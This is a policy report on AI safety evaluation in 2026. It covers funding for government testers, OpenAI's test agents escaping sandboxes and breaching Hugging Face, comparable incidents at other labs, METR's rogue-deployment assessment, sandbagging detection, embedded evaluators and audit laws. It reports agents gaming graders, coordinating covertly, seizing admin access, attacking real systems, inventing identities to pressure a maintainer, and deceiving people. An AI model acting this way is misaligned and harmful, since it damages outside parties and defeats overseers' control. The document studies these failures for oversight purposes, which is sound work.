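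AISI and CAISI differ more in published results than in funding. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but outsiders have much less published evidence for judging its work than for judging AISI's.

Neither AISI nor CAISI has direct regulatory powers, so legal powers can't explain AISI's better results. AISI's larger staff probably explains some of the difference, and its links with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre give other officials a way to act on its findings. CAISI also has strong researchers, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, but it has a less secure role in the decisions its tests are supposed to inform.

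### Whether such bodies should grow

Other organizations could do some of CAISI's work. IFP itself proposes few staff for general capability tests because companies already do them well. It expects other agencies to help build chemical, biological and nuclear tests, and thinks much of the research on backdoors can happen outside government. The NSA is now working on cyber tests. If companies also hire outside evaluators, as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to do, a large government center could duplicate their work. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the role of government testing was unclear in that situation.

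A small center also has less to lose if policy changes. An institute that grew quickly to 200 people could spend its first years recruiting and writing procedures, then find its results classified or ignored. Grants to independent groups would spread that risk, because no single official could stop all of them from publishing. Under H.R. 9363, the Commerce Department could take a more cautious approach and first study what authority and funding the center needs (House Science Committee, 2026).

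In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that were much better at cyberattacks. Officials called hurried meetings with banks, and weeks later the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP says the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings, and argues that with more funding CAISI could help it anticipate and respond to new developments. However, more evaluators at CAISI would not by themselves have given the infrastructure agency access to Mythos.

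Government testers also have advantages that outside groups can't easily match. They can use classified information about foreign AI projects, they don't depend on developers for income, and they can test models that no company has a commercial reason to examine closely, such as those of foreign competitors. AISI's work on test-time compute also helped other evaluators by showing that their usual compute limits could hide much of what a model can do. A university group would have struggled to pay for that work, and a developer has less reason to publish evidence that its models are more dangerous than earlier tests suggested.

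CAISI's current budget looks too small for its tasks. Even the administration's request would nearly double the $15 million it had in 2026, and IFP's limited version would cost about the same. The evidence for $84 million or $100 million is weaker, because IFP's estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how long tests last and Obernolte has not published a breakdown of his figure. Congress could fund the limited version now and make further growth depend on whether CAISI can hire enough experts, publish its methods and have its views considered before officials decide on a release.

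## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: a test that did not contain its agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has far more money and staff than METR, AISI or CAISI, so a small overall budget can't explain why the test failed to contain the agents.

### What OpenAI was testing

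The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can attack software. In each task, the agent has to use one particular flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products and let some agents work for much longer than its customers can. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

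OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. Many agents had tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

On Princeton's leaderboard, broken tasks distorted the scores. In ExploitGym they also made agents more likely to look for ways to cheat. Safety tests need the hardest tasks, so an evaluator can't delete every unsolved one. Experts would have to write reference solutions to show which tasks are possible.

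### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. In May, agents in training runs began to leave notes for one another on a shared internal service, and around 26 May an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to ExploitGym agents. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. The next day, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service, so they shut it down and fixed several weaknesses. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together, and OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

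Agents reached the internet the following day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face a day later, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after another internal alert, OpenAI recognised its part in the attack, and it announced this on 21 July.

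The alert that led to this discovery came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its monitoring raised alerts in June and early July, so more monitoring software alone would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI also needed people who understood what the alerts meant and were willing to stop a test.

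### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of those 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

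OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that most were trying to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could pass tasks they had already judged impossible. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. An evaluator who tests one agent at a time would not see this behaviour.

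The investigators initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, then returned twice, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the message board in the week of the attack.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for the three investigators to read themselves. If the average were 3 million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 working years to finish them. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, ten times the cost of HAL's first round. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

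OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, as well as how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could not run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators say OpenAI otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions.

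Wijk and colleagues therefore provide good independent evidence about the agents, but not about why OpenAI responded so slowly. The explanation for the delay comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired, including the security company CrowdStrike.

### Other tests that reached real systems

After OpenAI's announcement, other developers and AISI reported tests in which agents had attacked real targets. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* briefly describes the Meta and Google incidents.

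| Models tested | Who ran the environment | Stated cause | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Unknown software flaws, impossible tasks and very persistent agents | 21 July |
| Four Claude models, in four incidents | An outside partner of Anthropic | A misconfiguration left the internet open | 30 July, with a fourth incident added later |
| Claude Mythos 5 | AISI | AISI allowed internet access, and the model attacked a target outside the exercise | 4 August |
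| Meta's Muse | Irregular, a security company | A misconfiguration left the internet open | 5 August |
| Google's Gemini | Not given by KTVU | Not given by KTVU | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |

Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking out of anything, although the instructions said that Claude had no access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic at first thought the models had mistaken the internet for part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real.

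These attacks were rare, which made them hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs in which Claude had attacked real systems, or one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic usually checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample of these 141,000 would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99^6). According to the office of Rep. Casar, a congressman who had questioned the company, Anthropic started the search two days after OpenAI's announcement, when the earliest of the six was about three months old. The search also missed a set of transcripts that included an attack from January.

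AISI's incident had a different cause, because the institute had deliberately given agents live internet access in 122 runs. Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve information from a simulated network, but it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. Anthropic later replayed the run from shortly before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. A test setup that was fairly safe with one model could therefore be dangerous with the next.

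At the end of August, METR (2026) said that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Human attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March and probed its systems in May, and METR increased its spending on security.

### Four possible explanations

The reports best support the explanation that developers put too little engineering and monitoring into their test environments. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover all training and testing in which models used tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

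OpenAI already had better protection in its products. In one of its review systems, a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later tested this system on logs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also found that its agents were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that customers get. Some of these protections would spoil a test of maximum ability, because they discourage the attacks that the evaluator wants to measure. But a monitor that stops an agent only when it goes beyond the agreed target would interfere little with the test. OpenAI could have afforded such a monitor, so in its case the shortage came from its priorities.

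Poor coordination with contractors contributed to Anthropic's incidents and probably to Meta's. One partner built the environments where all four of Anthropic's incidents happened, and Anthropic did not notice for months that these environments were connected to the internet. But poor coordination can't explain what happened at OpenAI or AISI, which ran their own tests.

The evidence for haste is less direct. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, before its leaders knew how the agents had cooperated. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. As an experiment, it then trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations the model broke out of its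 sandbox and attacked other systems. Rushed training environments may therefore make later tests more dangerous. Neither company says a deadline caused its incidents, but companies would have little reason to say so if one had.

OpenAI's case gives some support to the idea that agents have become too capable for any affordable isolation. Its agents used previously unknown flaws, and the size of the test increased the risk. If 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past a barrier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. One is enough if it tells the others how. With two independent barriers of the same strength, the chance falls to about 0.02%. Real barriers often share weaknesses, so a second one usually helps less than this.

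Adding layers is expensive but evidently possible. Agents in Anthropic's and Meta's tests needed only an open connection, so those incidents don't show that isolation fails. In the autumn, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its new defences. The agents found more ways out, which OpenAI closed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. That is OpenAI's own judgement, and the result applies only to the agents it used.

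### What isolation and monitoring cost

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a figure for these repairs. OpenAI says that securing its research environments took substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It has put high-risk agents in separate virtual machines with two layers of network isolation and is building tools to shut down a test quickly.

Monitoring needs both computing and staff. After finding the January attack, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. Assuming each review used 50,000 tokens at $1 per million, the reviews would have cost $460,000. A large developer can easily pay that, but people still have to judge the serious cases. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of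 thousands of security incidents. Reviewing 20,000 incidents at one hour each would take ten people a year.

Outside evaluators now have to meet some of these costs too. Anthropic asks anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to cut off internet access by default, check the sandbox before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under supervision. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable and to monitor every run as it happens. The incidents justify these practices, but a small group may struggle to pay for them. If the extra checks took two days, they would use a fifth of the ten days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

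### Pauses and staff moves

After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own cyber tests. Both had resumed under the new rules by 31 August. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and most of that training was running again by the end of August.

Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers, equal to about 3% of its September staff, to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a security effort that began in April. The effort started too early to be a response to the July incidents, although Anthropic described it in the same announcement. By early summer, most teams had met their targets for returning to normal work. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

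OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

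If OpenAI spent the $19 billion it had forecast for training in 2026 evenly over the year, leaving the machines idle for 11 days would have cost about $570 million. The real loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI could use the machines for other work. But a hundred security engineers at an assumed $1 million a year each would cost $100 million a year, so preventing such a pause could be much cheaper than going through one.

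By late November, both companies had returned to most of their normal work. OpenAI had released new models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, and on 30 November it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic called this a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 specialists to security teams, but does not specify how long they will stay or how many will work on evaluations.

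### Who should investigate

METR proposed in July that independent researchers investigate serious incidents like this one. They would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They would also look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months but thought a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind.

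Anthropic has agreed to a broader review of its own incidents. METR initially has eight weeks, can read transcripts from outside the period of the attacks, and can talk to employees who have permission to share confidential information. In October, Anthropic also gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

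Both companies still chose their investigators and negotiated the terms. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators while taking credit for an independent review. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the US, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. Voluntary agreements are faster. OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood nine days after it linked its agents to the attack, while Congress would need much longer to set up a new investigator. However, a company with more to hide could refuse to make such an agreement.

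Critics also complain that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such incidents. Members of Congress can question companies, as Casar did, but their offices can't analyse thousands of agent transcripts. CAISI has researchers who could do that work, but in November 2026 it had neither the power to demand a company's logs nor the freedom to publish its findings, and it would need both to investigate a breach like this one and report on it publicly.

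## METR's Frontier Risk Report: what access to four companies made possible

Outside investigators reached OpenAI only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Earlier in 2026, METR had tried to find out in advance what agents might do inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used agents. A law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped METR negotiate the agreements. METR published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report.

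METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This could happen before a company releases the model, so a test timed for the release might come too late.

### Ability, inclination and safeguards

METR asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment, whether they would try, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. METR calls these means, motive and opportunity in its posts, collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

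METR judged the agents' ability using six benchmarks, its eight open-ended challenges, and the companies' accounts of what agents already did for them. It also considered what was missing from the evidence, since a company whose agents could do something valuable would probably have examples of it.

To judge inclination, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests, where agents had cheated. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded the user's limits and how much it did to hide this. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

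The strength of the safeguards depended largely on whether people could catch a misbehaving agent by reading its reasoning. Information about the models' architecture showed that the most capable ones could not work through a long series of steps without writing them out. A model rewarded for presentable reasoning may learn to leave out what drives its behaviour, but the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR concluded that monitoring the reasoning was likely to work, and that the companies' existing systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. According to METR's *Updates*, its employees also spent weeks inside Anthropic and, later in the year, OpenAI to test the companies' monitoring directly.

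METR found that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

The reassuring part of METR's conclusion concerns what a company could discover if it looked hard, and a company may notice much less in an ordinary week. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took weeks to understand what its alerts meant, although this was not a rogue deployment in the full sense because OpenAI had launched the agents itself.

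### What tests of a single model leave out

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limitations of this practice. Some of the worst harm could come from a model's use inside the company, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

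If a company sells model A while its engineers already use a stronger model B, an evaluator who shows that A can't escape from a sandbox has learned little about B. Even a thorough test of B would not show how many copies run inside the company, which passwords they can use, or whether anyone reads their logs.

METR's access reduced this uncertainty. The chance of a large, hidden rogue deployment is the chance that agents have the ability, times the chance that they then try, times the chance that they then escape detection, so it can't exceed any of the three. In a hypothetical example, if an evaluator knows only that agents are 90% likely to have the ability, the upper limit on the risk is 90%. If evidence about safeguards shows that an attempt would escape detection at most 2% of the time, the limit falls to 2%, even if the evaluator knows nothing about the agents' motives.

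METR says it could state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at release. But readers have to trust METR for part of the evidence, because it wrote a private report for each company and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed.

### Five levels of access

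| What the evaluator gets | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| A public interface with a usage cap | What can an ordinary customer get the model to do, at the least? |
| A version with safeguards off | What could an attacker do after getting past the safeguards? |
| The model's visible reasoning | Did the agent make a mistake, cheat or recognise the test? |
| Permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further | Does the model have abilities that instructions alone don't bring out? |
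| Internal records and staff | How does the company use its agents, what has gone wrong, and who would notice? |

The second level lets evaluators tell a weak model from a well-guarded one. For example, OpenAI explains that the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI models with the filters for cyberattacks switched off to measure the models' underlying ability. Testing the filtered product instead measures how well the filters work.

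Fine-tuning helps against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that training consistently brought out the hidden ability of such models, even with a single correct demonstration of the task, whereas prompting was unreliable. However, training sometimes also raised the scores of models that had hidden nothing. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate what a model can do, but a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging.

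When METR reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For a later review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

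Apollo Research wants evaluators to see records of training as well. Its proposal, described in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, has three tiers: intermediate versions of the model, the training data and rollouts, and the developer's decisions when it saw warning signs. In a test of intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, one scenario made the model choose between its grader's preferences and its developer's. A late version sided with the grader 87% of the time, and an earlier one 40%. An evaluator with access to only the late version could not have known that this tendency had grown during training.

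A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had internal transcripts, from which they could reconstruct what the agents had done. But they could not run the research model, so they couldn't test whether it would do the same thing again under different instructions.

### Whether permission or money is the main shortage

Most evaluators get far less access than METR had for its report. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they may have only days with a model and a shared, capped interface. Companies had described longer periods a year earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of AI developers. Two answers about the longest continuous access before a release were "more than three weeks" and "more than two weeks", though these maximums don't show what was typical.

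The cap and the window together limit how much testing can be done. If the cap is 1 million tokens a minute, the window is five days and four testers share the connection equally, each gets 1.8 billion tokens. That is enough for 36 attempts at 50 million tokens each, the larger budget in AISI's cyber tests. One tester with three weeks and the whole connection could make about 600 attempts. Donating to the tester would not raise the cap or extend the window, but the developer could do both.

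Lawrence Chan blames voluntary access for the expensive tests, short windows and limited interfaces. An evaluator who insists on another two weeks, or on a model version without safeguards, risks getting no access next time. If Chan is right, a larger budget would mostly pay for staff who would still have to wait for permission.

Chan's argument is convincing about testing time and the interface. METR had secured about $71 million in commitments by August, yet it had only ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The argument is weaker about the cost of tests. Unpublished software flaws are expensive because attackers want them too, and giving evaluators a legal right to test every model wouldn't change the price. Guaranteed access could still save some money, because evaluators who knew the dates in advance could prepare the environments without rushing.

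Nobody needs special permission to run public models, so lack of access can't explain why METR was late with time horizons for several of them in August. A shortage of staff, which money can ease, and METR's choice of larger projects explain the delay better. Lack of permission therefore seems to be the main obstacle for unreleased models, while shortages of staff and money are the main obstacles for public models and for building new tests. Neither permission nor more staff and money would solve the problem, which Chan also raised, that models increasingly recognise tests and cheat in them.

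Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, would have outside tests start during training, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Apollo also argues that these tests can run alongside training without delaying the release, so a developer would lose less by allowing several months for them.

### How independent METR is

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of the leading ones make or direct. METR says its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in the relevant report. But it relies on the companies for free tokens and needs their permission for each new project with unreleased models. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR called its tests with Anthropic and OpenAI informal pilots and said no formal arrangement committed a developer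 to give it access.

This dependence gives METR a reason to avoid offending the companies, but there is some evidence that it publishes unwelcome results anyway. It reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in June, and OpenAI still invited it back a month later for the Hugging Face investigation. But a company could punish an evaluator without cutting it off, for example by answering its questions more slowly, and outsiders would probably never know.

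Confidentiality more visibly limits what METR's employees can see and say. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see its output. Employees may compare published results but should not use non-public information to comment on a company. Outside official communications, METR also asks them to avoid blanket statements, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. If an employee made that claim and later tested a secret model that could do the task, they would have to stop making it, and their silence would reveal that such a model existed.

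The public therefore can't treat METR's silence about a model as reassurance. Redactions cause a similar problem. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, they meant that an expert who doubted the conclusion had little evidence to check.

### Testing a model without showing it the questions

Evaluators also need to keep their prompts secret, because a developer that receives them could train on them. The developer could give the evaluator the model's weights instead, but would risk losing a very expensive asset. According to MINT Lab's summary of the joint technical report *Double Blind Evals* (August 2026), no outside evaluator is known to have received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

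The trial in that report used a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory stays encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It worked in four steps:

1. Google supplied the code that runs the model, and the evaluator supplied the code for the test. Each could hide sensitive parts, but hidden code could call only approved functions that had no route to the network.
2. Both sides approved the code. The hardware then produced a signed statement of what was running, so that neither side could secretly substitute something else.
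3. The encrypted weights and prompts entered the enclave, and the model answered.
4. The results went only to the party that both sides had chosen in advance.

The evaluator was AVERI, an AI auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from an existing safety benchmark, graded the answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Google DeepMind (2026) sees the method as most useful for sensitive tests, such as those on cyberattacks or those run by governments. In an earlier test in 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute used the old public model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset, so neither side had real secrets to protect, as OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

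The 2026 trial still required trust in Google, because some of its code stayed closed to inspection and its own services signed and verified the statement about what was running. The trial also used a small model on a single chip and published no score. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing, so most of the burden comes from legal agreements and code review. Testing agents this way would be harder, because the tools and target machines would also have to fit inside the protected system. An enclave also can't show how a company uses or monitors its agents, which was central to METR's report.

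### The September pledges and what followed

Embedded evaluators avoid part of the confidentiality problem by working inside the company. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. The negotiations were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets.

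Anthropic began giving METR access in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

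OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows the main arrangements as they stood in late November.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad risk assessment by six people | Under way since October |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Under way |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developer's control; six people for four months | Agreed, no start date announced |
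| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | To start in early December |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then monitoring | First phase agreed, second agreed in outline |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Agreed |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise, as the nonprofit Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can use a handful of models and read their raw reasoning, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It needs OpenAI's approval for its staff and for any further access. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publish which requests OpenAI declined.

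Apollo can question only employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it may suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable (according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says this right to explain Apollo's limits is essential to the agreement.

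In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. In the Hugging Face case, those messages might have shown who had seen the alerts and why the tests continued. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI was retreating from the pledge. He also doubted that Goodfire's work counts as outside evaluation, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

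These restrictions matter less for narrow questions. Transluce can judge whether a set of alignment tests is good without reading staff messages. METR's broader question is whether a company would notice misbehaviour and act on it, and answering that requires the records and conversations that OpenAI restricts most. By late November, only METR's team at Anthropic had enough access to try to answer it.

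Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of six can't audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of its time keeping up with the developer's documents. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, or roughly 880 for each embedded evaluator. Placing six people in each of the four companies from the May report would take 24 people, almost as many as METR's whole technical staff. At the $592,000 a year per person assumed earlier, they would cost about $14 million a year. METR's new commitments would cover this for five years, but almost nobody would be left to build its tests.

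## Audit rules of 2026: who must test, who pays and who chooses the auditor

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements that either company could decline to renew. In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on outside audits, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Only the Illinois law requires developers to have an independent audit every year.

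| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 and SB 813 | EU AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must examine | Whether the developer follows the law and its own safety framework | Nothing, unless another law or a contract calls for an audit | Serious risks of the most capable models | Whether the company's safety controls work |
| Internal use of models | Covered | Depends on the audit | Unclear for models not offered in the EU | Covered during training and deployment |
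| Auditor's access | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | By agreement | The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code | Not specified |
| Who pays | Developer | Normally the client | Developer for its own tests, Commission for official ones | Not specified |
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Normally the client | Developer for its own tests, Commission for official ones | Company |
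| After a bad finding | A redacted public report, and fines for some violations | No set penalty for the developer | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model | The company's board oversees repairs |

### Illinois: an audit of the developer's own promises

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Its audit rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check that they do.

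The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* regulates models, but it covers much of what agents do. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident could be a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Developers must also explain how they manage risks from models they use internally, and normally have to send the state a summary of those risks every three months. An audit could therefore cover dangers that arise long before a release.

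The auditor mainly checks whether a developer kept its promises, which gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises in its framework to use 50 million tokens on every cyber task, while another promises "appropriate" testing. If both use 10 million per task, the auditor would have to report a deviation at the first company but perhaps not at the second. The auditor must also assess each company's internal controls in detail, so it could still criticise the second company's testing.

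The law gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It does not mention running the models or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer might disagree. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, and the law does not specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

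Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with any permitted redactions and send the redacted version to the state. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the framework. An auditor's criticism alone does not require a developer to stop using a model.

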